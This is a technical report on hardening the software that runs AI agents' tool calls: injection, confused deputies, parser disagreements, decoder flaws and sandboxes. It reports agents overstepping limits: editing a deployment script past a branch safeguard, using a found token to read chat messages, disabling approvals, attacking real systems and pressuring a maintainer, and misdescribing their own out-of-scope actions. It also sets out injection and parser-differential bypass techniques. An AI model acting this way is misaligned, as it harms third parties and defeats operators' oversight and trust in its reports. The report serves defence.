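# When an AI agent attacks its own tools: malformed tool arguments, input validation and sandbox hardening

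## The steps between a tool call and its effect

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop. At each step, the model outputs a tool call, which is a structured message that names a tool and gives its arguments. Tools are ordinary functions that perform operations such as running a shell command, querying a database or opening a file. The harness is the program around the model. It reads the model's output, runs the tools and returns the results, which the model uses to make the next call. The tool wrapper is the code that turns a call's arguments into an actual operation.

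This report is about the software that executes an agent's tool calls, whereas much research on agent security deals with how an outsider can mislead the model. It assumes an adversarial agent that chooses every argument to exceed its permissions. The cause may be a hostile web page, a training flaw or the agent's own plan, but the software has to handle the same arguments in each case. Two familiar defences are input validation, which rejects bad values before anything runs, and a sandbox, which limits the effects of whatever does run by restricting the files, processes, network addresses and system calls a program can reach. How well they work depends on where they are applied along the path of a call.

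### One call, from text to result

Take a toy tool, `list_notes`. Several projects keep their notes in one database, the agent works for project 7, and the tool should list the titles of that project's notes from a given year. Its only argument is `year`, which the developer declared as a string. (A number would have been wiser.)

The model learns of the tool from a description. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools, that description includes an `inputSchema`, a machine-readable statement of the arguments and their types, as Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies. The model then writes something like this:

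```
{"name": "list_notes", "arguments": {"year": "2024"}}
```

With that its part is over. "The model never runs anything on its own," in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*.

The model chose those bytes based on everything it had read up to that point. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agent software, lists user goals, retrieved documents and tool outputs among the sources that a security analysis should track, along with the arguments the model emits. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) wrote out a complete tool call, choosing the tool and arguments themselves, and asked the model to repeat it verbatim. The model did, and the harness ran the repeated text as a request, so a correctly formatted call doesn't show who composed it. They reproduced this in six harness frameworks.

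The harness decodes the text into a structure with a tool name and a field called `year`. Everything downstream relies on that reading, and if two programs parse the same bytes differently, one can approve a call that the other never runs. A schema check then tests whether a tool by that name exists and whether `year` is present and is a string. The check is useful but weak, because any file path, sentence or fragment of SQL (the query language of most databases) is a string, just as `2024` is. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), a system that searches for flaws in MCP servers, relies on this weakness. Its prompts lead an agent to fill in arguments that have the right type but contain a harmful value.

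Next the wrapper goes to work. It holds a template that the developer wrote, and it pastes the value into the gap:

```
SELECT title FROM notes WHERE project = 7 AND year = {year}
```

The resulting string combines the developer's text, which is everything outside the braces, with the agent's text, which replaces them, and nothing in the string records which is which. An interpreter then executes it. For `list_notes` the interpreter is the database engine; for other tools it is a shell, the file system or the operating system's kernel. The engine receives the query over a connection that the wrapper opened with its own login, so it runs all of it with the wrapper's full authority. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) uses the standard name, a taint-style vulnerability, for the flow of untrusted input into a sensitive operation,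 and treats language models as one more source of such input for software that already had the weakness.

Where the wrapper runs determines whose machine is at risk. Anthropic distinguishes client tools, such as its `bash` and `text_editor` tools, which run in the developer's application, from server tools, such as web search, which run on Anthropic's side.

Finally, the result goes back to the model. It includes titles written by whoever wrote the notes, and these help shape the next call. Errors go back too. The MCP specification advises clients to pass validation errors to the model so that it can correct the argument and retry. This saves effort when the model is honest, but an adversarial agent learns why its argument was rejected and gets another attempt. The specification also requires servers to limit the rate of calls, which slows repeated attempts but doesn't stop them. Checks on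 tool arguments therefore have to work even against an attacker who has read their error messages.

### Injection as a change in the parse tree

Injection happens at the pasting step. The developer meant a value as data, but the interpreter reads it as part of the program. Defining exactly when this has occurred requires looking at how the interpreter parses the text. An interpreter uses a grammar to arrange the text into a parse tree. The tree's leaves, from left to right, are the words and symbols of the text, and each node above them is a unit such as a number, a comparison or a whole condition.

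Su and Wassermann, in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006), built their definition on that tree. The developer first picks a set *U* of node kinds that an input may fill. A query *q*, assembled from constant strings and inputs, is an injection attack if

1. *q* has a valid parse tree *T*, and
2. for at least one input, *T* has no node whose kind belongs to *U* and whose leaves are exactly that input.

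The first condition leaves out gibberish, which the database would reject anyway. The second can be drawn. Let *U* contain only numbers, let parentheses mark the nodes of the tree, and let angle quotes mark the agent's value. Two values for `year` give

```
(project = 7) AND (year = «2024»)

((project = 7) AND (year = «2024)) OR (1 = 1»)
```

The first value, `2024`, fills a single number node. The second, `2024 OR 1=1`, is a textbook SQL injection. It passes the schema check because it is a valid string. AND binds more tightly than OR in SQL, so the tree now has an OR at the top, with the developer's restriction to project 7 on one side and a comparison that is always true on the other. The query therefore returns every project's notes. In the second line, the quotes cross the parentheses because no node holds exactly the agent's value.

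Su and Wassermann's checker, SQLCHECK, works almost exactly like this. It surrounds each input with marker strings, lets the application build its query, and parses the result with a grammar that allows markers only around a permitted node. On the PHP versions of five web applications, it blocked all 18,424 attack requests and let through all 3,824 legitimate ones, at roughly 3 milliseconds a query. The counts for the Java-based versions were the same. However, the attacks came from published advisories and similar lists, and none were written with SQLCHECK in mind. The markers were random four-letter strings, and Su and Wassermann concede that an attacker could find them by exhaustive search, which is easy for an agent in a loop. Putting a discovered marker in an input would violate SQLCHECK's assumption that no input contains one, so their fix is to escape any marker that appears in the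 input.

Ray and Ligatti, in *Defining Code-injection Attacks* (2012), found that the definition misses some attacks and flags some harmless inputs. If an input puts the function call `exit()` where a number should go, it fills one complete node of the kind "function call", so it passes if *U* permits that kind, even though it is code. Conversely, an application might join a file name and an extension from two inputs inside one quoted string. This is harmless, but neither input fills a node by itself, so SQLCHECK raises an alarm. Ray and Ligatti propose instead that injected symbols may only form closed values, meaning fully evaluated terms that contain no variables, such as a number or a quoted string.

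One can answer the first objection by leaving function calls out of *U*. Ray and Ligatti reply that it is unclear how a developer would know which kinds to leave out, which is a fair point about a grammar as large as SQL's. This matters less for a tool wrapper, which can permit only literal values and require each value to stay inside the literal that the developer reserved for it. That rule rejects `exit()` and accepts the two-part file name.

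The same idea gives a test for the code that builds the text. *Towards More Security in Data Exchange* (2015) considers "unparsers", programs that write a tree out as text. Let *x* be the tree the developer intends, with the agent's value sitting in it as a single piece of data. A correct builder satisfies

parse(unparse(*x*)) = *x*

for every *x*, hostile data included. The `list_notes` template fails: a tree with one very odd year goes in, and a tree with an OR at the top comes out.

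### Malformed arguments, and well-formed ones that do harm

An argument is malformed here when it breaks an assumption built into the wrapper. `2024 OR 1=1` satisfied the schema but broke the assumption that `year` holds a year. The assumption need not concern syntax. A file name with enough `..` steps is a single unit in any grammar, so the parse-tree definition does not cover it, but it still leads out of the directory the developer intended.

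Such failures are easy to miss because nothing crashes. Ananto and colleagues built ToFu to find calls that return normally but violate the tool's own description, and ran it on 273 MCP servers. Of 508 candidate bugs, manual review discarded 103 as not vulnerable and 152 as duplicates. The remaining 253 were reproducible bugs in 118 servers, where the code did not enforce assumptions written in the tools' descriptions. Only three were injections into operating-system commands. Another 64 were path traversals, in which a file name resolves to a place outside its intended directory, and 115 were cases of a tool returning unescaped input in its output, which is less serious in most settings. The sample is not random because it excludes servers that needed credentials or a working backend, whose developers may well have taken more care.

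Suppose the agent also has permission to use `delete_notes`, which removes project 7's notes from a given year, and it asks for 2024. The argument is a number, fills one node of the parse tree and breaks no one's assumptions, but the call deletes a year of work. A better parser will not catch this, because the argument is well formed. Su and Wassermann drew the same boundary. They treat the constant parts of a query as the programmer's intention, so if the programmer wrote a program that drops a needed table, that program does not count as attacked. The extreme case is a tool whose argument is a whole shell command or program. The developer lets the agent supply the entire parse tree, so any value that parses is allowed and none counts as injection.

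Validation and sandboxing therefore do different jobs. Validation relies on predicting how the interpreter will treat a value, so it can reject only what its author foresaw. A sandbox limits what a program can do when it runs. If its policy puts a file out of reach, any attempt to open the file fails, whichever argument caused it (containers and virtual machines enforce this in different ways). But a policy that lets a program write to the notes permits erasing them entirely as well as editing them carefully. A sandbox also restricts only what runs inside it, and wrappers often run outside, with credentials that the agent itself never holds.

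### The confused deputy

That last arrangement is called a confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to its own directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records with debugging output.

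The compiler was a "confused deputy", a privileged program that an unprivileged caller had manipulated into using its privilege on the caller's behalf. The file name was well formed, and no injection took place.

Hardy gives several reasons why checking the file name would have been a poor repair. Users had legitimate reasons to send output to other directories. The directory's name did not exist yet when the programmers wrote the compiler. A rule against the billing file would have protected only one of several sensitive files. And the code was correct when they wrote it, and became wrong only when somebody added the licence. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and its user's permissions, with no way to specify which it was using when it asked to open a file. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program specify this, but soon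 found applications that needed more than two sources. Hardy prefers to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user who has no capability for the billing file cannot have the compiler write there.

Tool wrappers are deputies of this kind. `list_notes` connects with a login that can read every project's notes, but it serves an agent entitled to only one project's. If the tool took the project number as an argument, the agent could request project 8's notes with a well-formed call. MCP has lately made such arguments more prominent. The July 2026 revision dropped the protocol-level session, so a server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, issues a handle that the model passes back as an ordinary argument (Model Context Protocol,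 2026). In line with Hardy's argument, the specification states that "a handle is a name, not a capability" and that a server that authenticates its callers should check the caller's authorisation against the handle on every call. The protocol does not enforce this advice.

### What "bounded" means

It is tempting to call a tool secure once nobody can think of an argument that breaks it. Against an adversarial agent the useful claim is stronger. Let *a* stand for any argument the agent can send and *s* for any state the system can be in, including states that the agent's earlier calls produced. Let Effects(*a*, *s*) be everything the call changes or reveals. The tool is bounded by a stated set *B* if

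Effects(*a*, *s*) ⊆ *B* for every *a* and every *s*.

For `list_notes`, *B* might be that the call reveals only the titles of project 7's notes and changes nothing. One bad value is enough to show that the pasted template does not meet this bound. A check that accepts only values of exactly four digits restores the bound by rejecting the bad value. A database login that can read only project 7's titles also restores it, because the injected query then has nothing more to return. The login could still be used to run slow queries that burden the database engine, so a complete *B* would also limit load.

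Testing can refute a bound, as ToFu did for 118 servers, but a minute of random inputs per tool, the time Ananto and colleagues allowed, cannot establish one. A proof can establish a bound if its assumptions hold. Su and Wassermann prove that, if the checker and the database use the same grammar, their algorithm permits a query exactly when the query parses and is not an attack by their definition, for every input. The trusted base is all the code that must be correct for such a claim to hold, including the database's parser.

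The set *B* also needs scrutiny. Su and Wassermann stated such a bound for SQLCHECK. They wrote that even under the most permissive policy, an input inside a comparison could at most change the number of rows a query returns, and could not run external code. Ray and Ligatti's `exit()` is a function call inside a comparison, so that bound was too small for any database that lets queries call functions, as the major ones do. A correct bound can still allow too much harm. For example, "deletes any of project 7's notes" is a true bound on `delete_notes`.

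## Deciding what to assume about the agent

Most agents send sensible arguments most of the time, so a bound that holds for every argument can look like overkill. Whether it is depends on who might send the bad ones. Suppose the company also keeps its notes as files, with one directory per project, and a tool called `read_note` opens files for the agent that works on project 7. One day the wrapper receives this:

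```
{"name": "read_note", "arguments": {"file": "../project-8/budget.txt"}}
```

Four quite different agents could have written it:

- An agent that errs has lost track of which directory it is in.
- A steered agent has read a note in which somebody planted an instruction to fetch the budget.
- A determined agent takes any route to finish its task. It needs a cost figure, and project 7's notes don't contain one.
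- A hostile agent is after project 8's data for its own ends, and has picked a request that looks like a slip.

The wrapper gets identical bytes from all four. The differences appear afterwards, in what the agent does once the wrapper has refused.

### After the refusal

An agent that gets a path wrong usually reads the error message, corrects the path and retries, which is harmless. A mistake about its environment can do harm. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, ran exercises in which OpenAI models had to break into a fictional target, and told the models that they had no internet access. A misconfiguration gave them access anyway, and the target's invented name happened to match a real domain. OpenAI (2026) reported that one model mistook the real website for the simulated one, exploited a basic vulnerability in it, and then found and used credentials to operate the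 site. The model acted deliberately, but on a false belief about where it was. Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models reached the open internet after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access.

An outside attacker who steers an agent through planted text can prepare in advance. If the harness is open source, the attacker can install a copy, read the wrapper's code and adjust the text until it produces the desired call. The defender therefore has to assume that the attacker knows the source, even if the model has never seen it. The attacker can also try many times. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts the model's resistance to instructions planted in third-party content at 99.79% in OpenAI's own automated tests. If attempts were independent, a 0.21% failure rate would give the attacker an even chance of at least one success in about 330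 attempts. On a separate set of 1,810 attacks curated by the testing company Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

An agent that is blocked may look for another way. OpenAI tested this by starting runs just after something had blocked the agent. When the obstacle was part of the environment, such as an access-denied error, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. In another test, a second model had reviewed a command, refused it and told the agent not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get past that refusal in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying a similar command, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in a badly configured review system. Astra never tried to get past it. The tests differ in other ways too, but the results suggest that a refusal that states the rule works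 better than a bare error.

Determined agents also chain tools together, so a check on one tool does little to limit them if another tool reaches the same data. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked Astra to add fake users to a test workspace. When the normal interface blocked this, the agent opened an administrative connection to the underlying database and created the memberships there.

Several instances of an agent can do more together than one can alone. On very hard hacking problems, 43% of a sample of Sol's runs included speculation about whether other agents were present and how to contact them, compared with under 4% for Astra. OpenAI also built a simulated message board filled with improper instructions, and revised it repeatedly to tempt models into using it. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged with it in 27% and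 never followed the instructions. If agents share any place where they can write, a limit on each agent's calls doesn't limit the group, and an error message that one agent receives can help the others.

The defender also can't rely on the agent to say what it did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked models about out-of-scope actions they had attempted in its hacking tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models described those actions as wrong less than half the time. Some of this may be misunderstanding, but a false report misleads the operator even if unintentional.

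A hostile agent can do all of this on purpose. It can also send ordinary requests for weeks before attacking, collect error messages through mistakes that look innocent, and spread an attack over calls that each look harmless. AISI gave two OpenAI models the goal of taking over a hardened simulated company network, and both succeeded in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. The median run of the faster model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. The models were also told to attack, so the result is evidence of their ability but not of their inclination. The same is true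 of results from SandboxEscapeBench, where agents are instructed to escape.

Hiding the details of the environment is a weak defence against any of the four. AISI sandboxed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and took some initial countermeasures against leaks. The agent still identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the organisation's research.

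### What the agent controls, and what it must not

For design purposes, the four cases reduce to one division. The agent controls

- the value of every argument;
- the order of its calls and how often it repeats them;
- their timing, including two calls at once if the harness allows it;
- the names and contents of the files it writes; and
- its own account of what it did.

It must not control

- the code of the harness and the tool wrappers;
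- the policy, meaning the permission settings, the lists of what is allowed and the rules for when a person must approve;
- the logs; or
- the credentials that the wrappers use.

This division fails most easily with files. If the harness loads its permission settings from a directory that the agent can write to, the agent can also change the policy. In the notation of the previous section, the agent must not be able to change any part of the state *s* that enforces the bound *B*.

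OpenAI's system card contains examples of agents crossing this line during ordinary coding work, taken from a simulation that replayed real tasks from inside the company. One user asked Astra to deploy urgent changes from an unreviewed branch, but a safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch. The agent edited the deployment script to make an exception, then tried to deploy. When another user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, it found a secret token in a running service's settings and used it to read the company's chat messages as that service. In a third case, it set up a recurring helper with broader permissions than the job required and turned off approval for individual actions. In all three cases, the agent was trying to do its job and nobody had attacked it.

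Much of the standard advice on input validation comes from web applications, where an attacker starts outside with a few text fields and running code on the server would be a major success. An agent can often run code by design, since coding agents need to do so to be useful. It may also have a writable disk, a network connection and a nearby wrapper that holds credentials. The main concern with such an agent is therefore what its code can reach.

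Defending against an agent also differs from defending a website in smaller ways. A website can hide the details of its errors, which a harness normally passes back. It can also block an address that sends suspicious requests, whereas blocking an agent stops work that somebody wanted done. But the defender also has some advantages that a website lacks. Tool calls pass through the harness, which can record or delay each one, or stop the agent and restore the machine to an earlier state. These advantages last only while the agent has no other route to the outside, which is one more reason to keep the harness and its logs out of the agent's reach.

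### Agents that crossed boundaries without instructions to do so

The best-known early case is in the system card for o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. OpenAI was testing the model on a hacking exercise whose target container had failed to start. The agent scanned the network and found that a misconfiguration had exposed the service that manages containers on the host. It first tried to repair the target, then used the service to start a modified copy of it that printed the answer. OpenAI considered the behaviour benign, and it resembles what a resourceful administrator might do. But the agent had taken control of a service that belonged to the test equipment, and the assumption that nothing inside the exercise could reach that service had proved false.

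In its hacking tests, AISI checked whether models tried to reach their goals through actions that were out of scope or against the rules. By July 2026, it had found that every model it checked did so at least some of the time. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol's rate as 12.6%. Some models cheated by searching the internet for solutions. Others attacked systems outside the exercise, including the one they were running on. In one test that a misconfiguration had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own infrastructure. AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks the details of a model's training matter a good deal.

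A more serious case followed within days. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. One agent also left messages and accounts for others on the same exercise, and later agents used them. The 10 runs are therefore not independent, so 10 out of 122 is not a reliable rate.

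AISI had enabled internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking activity. The instructions listed the networks that were in scope and named several systems that were not, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. This error explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

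No agent tried to break out of the sandbox during these runs. The agents reached real people through network access that the sandbox's policy allowed, so a stronger sandbox with the same policy would not have prevented this.

AISI then built a simulation of this kind of situation, in which internet access seems to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts at the task have failed. Other language models simulated the tools, so no real systems were within reach. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results for a pre-release version of Astra, again with its classifiers off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people will install) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra often asked for permission first, and an automated reply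 told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI's system card also reports on the Institute's simulation, but with different numbers. Astra attacked in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not specify whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% and the 29.2% must cover different runs or different behaviour, so combining them would be a mistake. The drop to 2 still shows that one clear statement of scope prevented most of the attacks, but not all.

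Astra also often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, these results are much weaker evidence of what it would do in a real environment. That objection is fair, but it assumes that models are good at telling simulated environments from real ones. In earlier real incidents, models from other companies wrongly declared parts of their environment simulated before they acted out of scope.

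### Whether the assumption costs too much

A developer might reply that all this evidence comes from hacking exercises with the safeguards off, and that designing for a hostile agent imposes a daily burden to guard against something that almost never happens. There is good evidence that it is this rare. In OpenAI's replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitoring model flagged 34 of Astra's runs for behaviour that a user would strongly object to, and none for behaviour that belonged to a broader misaligned plan. Anthropic searched its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. On this evidence, determined agents are an occasional nuisance in ordinary work, and deliberately hostile ones have not appeared.

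However, 34 in 54,218 is about one task in 1,600, so a company that runs 10,000 such tasks a day would see about six cases a day at that rate. It is also hard to predict the rate in one setting from the rate in another. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI planted tempting targets in the infrastructure around some very hard hacking problems. Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs, while Astra left them alone in every run. Yet in AISI's simulation, Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol.

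The wrapper should treat all four agents as hostile because it cannot tell them apart and because checking their arguments burdens an honest agent very little. The more common reply to the developer gives only the first reason, which is not enough by itself. A shopkeeper can't tell thieves from customers either, but doesn't search everybody at the door. An agent that sent `../project-8/budget.txt` by mistake is better off with a refusal. If an agent legitimately needs that file, somebody can grant it access, which is safer than a loose check that lets every agent read every project.

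AISI's results suggest that judging the agent's intentions would be unreliable, even though the harness has the whole conversation and often the model's written reasoning. Models often did not mention the forbidden action in their reasoning, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. After the July incident, AISI advised that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries."

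Other precautions against a hostile agent are more demanding. Running each task in its own virtual machine takes computing resources, cutting off the network makes some tasks impossible, and asking a person to approve actions takes that person's time. These precautions defend against patient or cooperating agents and skilled attacks on the sandbox itself, so how many of them a team adopts should depend on what the agent could reach if it got through. A team whose agent summarises public documents on a disposable machine can reasonably adopt few of them. It should still check the `file` argument, because the same few lines of code stop both a lost agent and a hostile one.

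## Decoding the call and checking its form

A wrapper can refuse `../project-8/budget.txt` only if other software has correctly identified that string as the file name. The decoder, which finds the tool call in the model's output, handles the agent's bytes before any check does, so it is the first thing an adversarial agent can attack. It also normally runs outside the sandbox.

### Finding the call in the output

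*Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a security analysis of eight coding agents, distinguishes two ways to extract a tool call from a model's output. With provider-side calls, the harness sends its tool descriptions to the model provider, whose software finds each call in the output and returns it in a separate field. With a custom format, the harness prompts the model to write calls in a set notation, such as XML tags or a JSON block, and searches the reply for them.

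A custom format mixes prose and tool calls in the same text, so a decoder that only searches for tags will also run a call that the model was just quoting from a note. Decoding calls on the provider's side doesn't remove this problem, because the provider's software also has to separate calls from prose. But many harnesses then share one decoder, so a fix reaches all of them.

Some systems restrict what the model can write. At every step, a model gives each possible next token (a short piece of text) a probability, and the serving software picks one. Constrained decoding first removes the tokens that would break a given grammar, so even a hostile model cannot produce them. If the grammar fixes the fields and their order, no field can appear twice. But a grammar with a free string field still allows a path like `../project-8/budget.txt`, and a reply that hits its length limit can break off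 halfway through a call. The harness also depends on the server to apply the grammar correctly, so it should still decode strictly.

### A decoder that ran its input

In many custom formats, every value arrives as text and the decoder has to convert it, for example by turning the characters `[1, 2]` into a list of two numbers. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models on a server, had a decoder for the calls of a coding model named Qwen3-Coder. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, this decoder converted arguments with Python's `eval()` function, which runs text as a Python expression. `eval()` turns `[1, 2]` into a list, but if the expression calls a function, it runs that function too.

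Any authenticated user who could get the model to pass code as an argument could therefore run that code on the server. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025) dates the flaw's publication to August 2025, and according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141*, version 0.10.1.1 removed the call to `eval()`. The developers had assumed an argument would be a literal, such as a number or a list. A parser that accepts only literals enforces that assumption.

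The code ran on the model server before the harness received the call, so later defences such as a schema check or a sandbox around the tools could not have stopped it. A decoder needs no credentials or network access, so a team that writes its own can run it in a process that has neither.

Decoders can also fail by using up a machine's memory or processor time. The research poster *Cross-language fuzzing framework for JSON parsers* (Kivalo and Ginzboorg, 2026) reports five such flaws. In one parser, deeply nested arrays overflowed the memory that tracks the nesting. In an unnamed web server, a slow method of reading numbers let a request tie up the processor. A decoder can guard against cases like these by limiting the length and depth of a call as it reads.

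### Calls to tools that nobody offered

After the decoder produces a tool name, the harness has to check whether the agent may use that tool. Lee and colleagues found harnesses that skipped this check. One coding agent had a read-only mode that was supposed to disable file writing, but when the model wrote a call to the file-writing tool in the agent's XML notation, the harness ran it. A second agent also ran calls to disabled tools.

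Model providers didn't reliably block calls to tools that the harness hadn't listed. In the 2025 study, OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's APIs refused these calls, but Anthropic's passed them on. No standard made either the provider or the harness responsible for the check, so harness developers could easily assume that the provider had done it. Leaving a tool off the list only avoids telling the model about it, and an adversarial agent can guess the name or know it from the source code. The harness should look up the name in every call in the table it used to build the list, and refuse the call if the name is missing.

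A related flaw in one agent was that each command included a yes-or-no field for whether a person had to approve it, and the model filled in that field. Lee and colleagues hid an instruction in a file name inside a third-party module. When the model read the name in a directory listing, it set the field to "no", and the command ran without approval. A hostile agent could set the field to "no" without any hidden instruction. Calls shouldn't include such a field, because decisions about permission belong in the harness, which can make them from the tool name and its own settings.

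These were three of the 15 security issues that Lee and colleagues list. Six others involved commands that got past a parser or a list of allowed commands, three involved file access, two involved other gaps in approval, and one let the agent leak data through a diagram. The researchers combined flaws with planted instructions to run arbitrary commands through five of the eight agents and extract files from anywhere on the machine through four, all without a user's approval. The list excludes reports that vendors dismissed as intended behaviour. Lee and colleagues withheld the agents' names because disclosure was still under way, so readers can't tell which flaws remain.

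### One object, two readings

Suppose a security team adds a separate checker in front of `read_note`. The checker parses the arguments, confirms that the file belongs to project 7, and forwards the original text to the wrapper. The agent sends

```
{"file": "plan.txt", "file": "../project-8/budget.txt"}
```

The key `file` appears twice. If the checker's parser keeps the first value and the wrapper's parser keeps the last, the checker approves `plan.txt` but the wrapper opens project 8's budget. The check was correct for the value it received, and neither parser reports an error.

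The JSON standard leaves open how parsers should handle duplicate keys, as the security company Bishop Fox pointed out in a comparison of 49 parsers. Most parsers keep the last value. Seven of the 49 kept the first, according to Trail of Bits' *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025), and none of the seven was the most common parser in its language. PortSwigger quotes Bishop Fox's lead researcher, Jake Miller, as saying that such differences persist because they are harmless within a single parser, so nobody classes them as vulnerabilities in it.

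The agent doesn't always need an exact duplicate of a field name. The standard parser of Go, a language common in server software, ignores case, so `FILE` sets the field `file` even when a correctly spelled `file` came earlier. Almost no other parser does this, so a checker written in another language would usually ignore `FILE` as an unknown field. Go's parser also matches the old long s (ſ) to `s` and the kelvin sign to `k`. Trail of Bits, a company that audits software, attributes many serious vulnerabilities to the case rule, including some it found in its own audits.

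Parsers that agree on the fields can still read different values from them. Many parsers, including JavaScript's, store every number in a 64-bit floating-point format that can represent each whole number up to 2⁵³ but not 2⁵³ + 1. If the agent asks for note 9007199254740993, a checker in Python reads the number exactly, but a wrapper in JavaScript opens note 9007199254740992.

Unicode causes similar trouble because it often has several codes for what a reader would call the same character. Normalisation converts these variants to a single form. One common type turns the wide full stop and wide slash of East Asian typesetting into `.` and `/`. If a name contains these wide characters, a checker that searches for `../` before normalisation finds nothing, and the wrapper then creates that sequence when it normalises the name.

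Attackers can use null bytes (bytes with the value zero) to exploit two conventions for where a string ends. Programs in the C tradition stop at the first null byte, while others store the string's length. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) describes an attack on the certificates that vouch for a website's identity. The attacker requested a certificate for PayPal's address followed by a null byte and the attacker's own domain. The issuing authority read the whole name, which ended in the attacker's domain, and issued the certificate. Some browsers stopped at the null byte and accepted the certificate as PayPal's. In the same way, a check that permits only names ending in `.txt` would approve `keys.db` followed by a null byte and `.txt`, but a C library would open `keys.db`.

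Such disagreements are common. Kivalo and Ginzboorg tested 41 parsers from ten programming languages and two database engines, and found exploitable discrepancies in 59.7% of the tested pairs. The poster does not define "exploitable", so the percentage is hard to interpret. More concrete evidence comes from their audit of about 20 open-source projects, in which they found three ways to bypass input validation. In one, an attacker could bypass a server's JSON schema check if the server behind it used a different parser. In another, HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, usually extracted different values from untrusted JSON than the servers behind it did.

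### Why agreement is hard to prove

Language-theoretic security explains why testing and patching have not ended these disagreements. This approach treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language, meaning the set of texts that some grammar accepts. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, argues that programs that exchange messages are secure only if their parsers perform equivalent computations, and whether anyone can verify that equivalence depends on the grammar.

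A grammar *G* accepts a set of texts, *L*(*G*). The question is whether *L*(*G*) = *L*(*H*) for two grammars *G* and *H*.

- Regular grammars cannot describe nesting of unlimited depth. An algorithm can always decide whether two of them accept the same texts.
- Deterministic context-free grammars allow unlimited nesting, but a parser with a stack can still read their texts from left to right without guessing. Equivalence remains decidable.
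- For context-free grammars in general, equivalence is undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every pair. The same holds for more expressive grammars.

Even a proof that *L*(*G*) = *L*(*H*) would not be enough for a tool wrapper, because two parsers can accept the same text and extract different values from it, as the duplicate key showed. If *C*(*t*) is the structure that the checker reads from a text *t* and *E*(*t*) is the structure that the executing program reads, a safe design needs

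*C*(*t*) = *E*(*t*) for every *t* that the checker approves.

Whether two parsers agree is undecidable in general, though someone may still prove that a particular pair does. But many parsers are hand-written code with no separate grammar to compare. Ali and Smith note in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* that even separating a parser from the code around it is difficult.

Sassaman and colleagues conclude that designers should choose the weakest input language that meets their needs, and treat any extra expressive power as a privilege granted to the attacker. The arguments of `read_note` need only one object containing one string. A regular grammar can describe exactly those objects, but not all of JSON, because JSON allows lists to be nested to any depth.

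They also named JSON as arguably the closest format to their recommendation for exchanging nested data. Kivalo and Ginzboorg's results suggest that this overrates JSON, but they don't undermine the principle. JSON's grammar is simple, but its standard left the meaning of some grammatical texts undefined, and parser authors interpreted them differently. seriot.ch (2016) ran selected parsers on a collection of difficult files and found no two that behaved identically. A simple format therefore also needs a definite meaning for every text it accepts.

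### Parsing once

The condition above holds automatically if only one program ever reads the agent's text. In Python, the decoder for `read_note` could look like this:

```
def no_duplicates(pairs):
    fields = dict(pairs)
    if len(fields) != len(pairs):
        raise ValueError("duplicate key")
    return fields

fields = json.loads(text, object_pairs_hook=no_duplicates)
if set(fields) != {"file"} or type(fields["file"]) is not str:
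    raise ValueError("expected one string, 'file'")
call = ReadNote(file=fields["file"])
```

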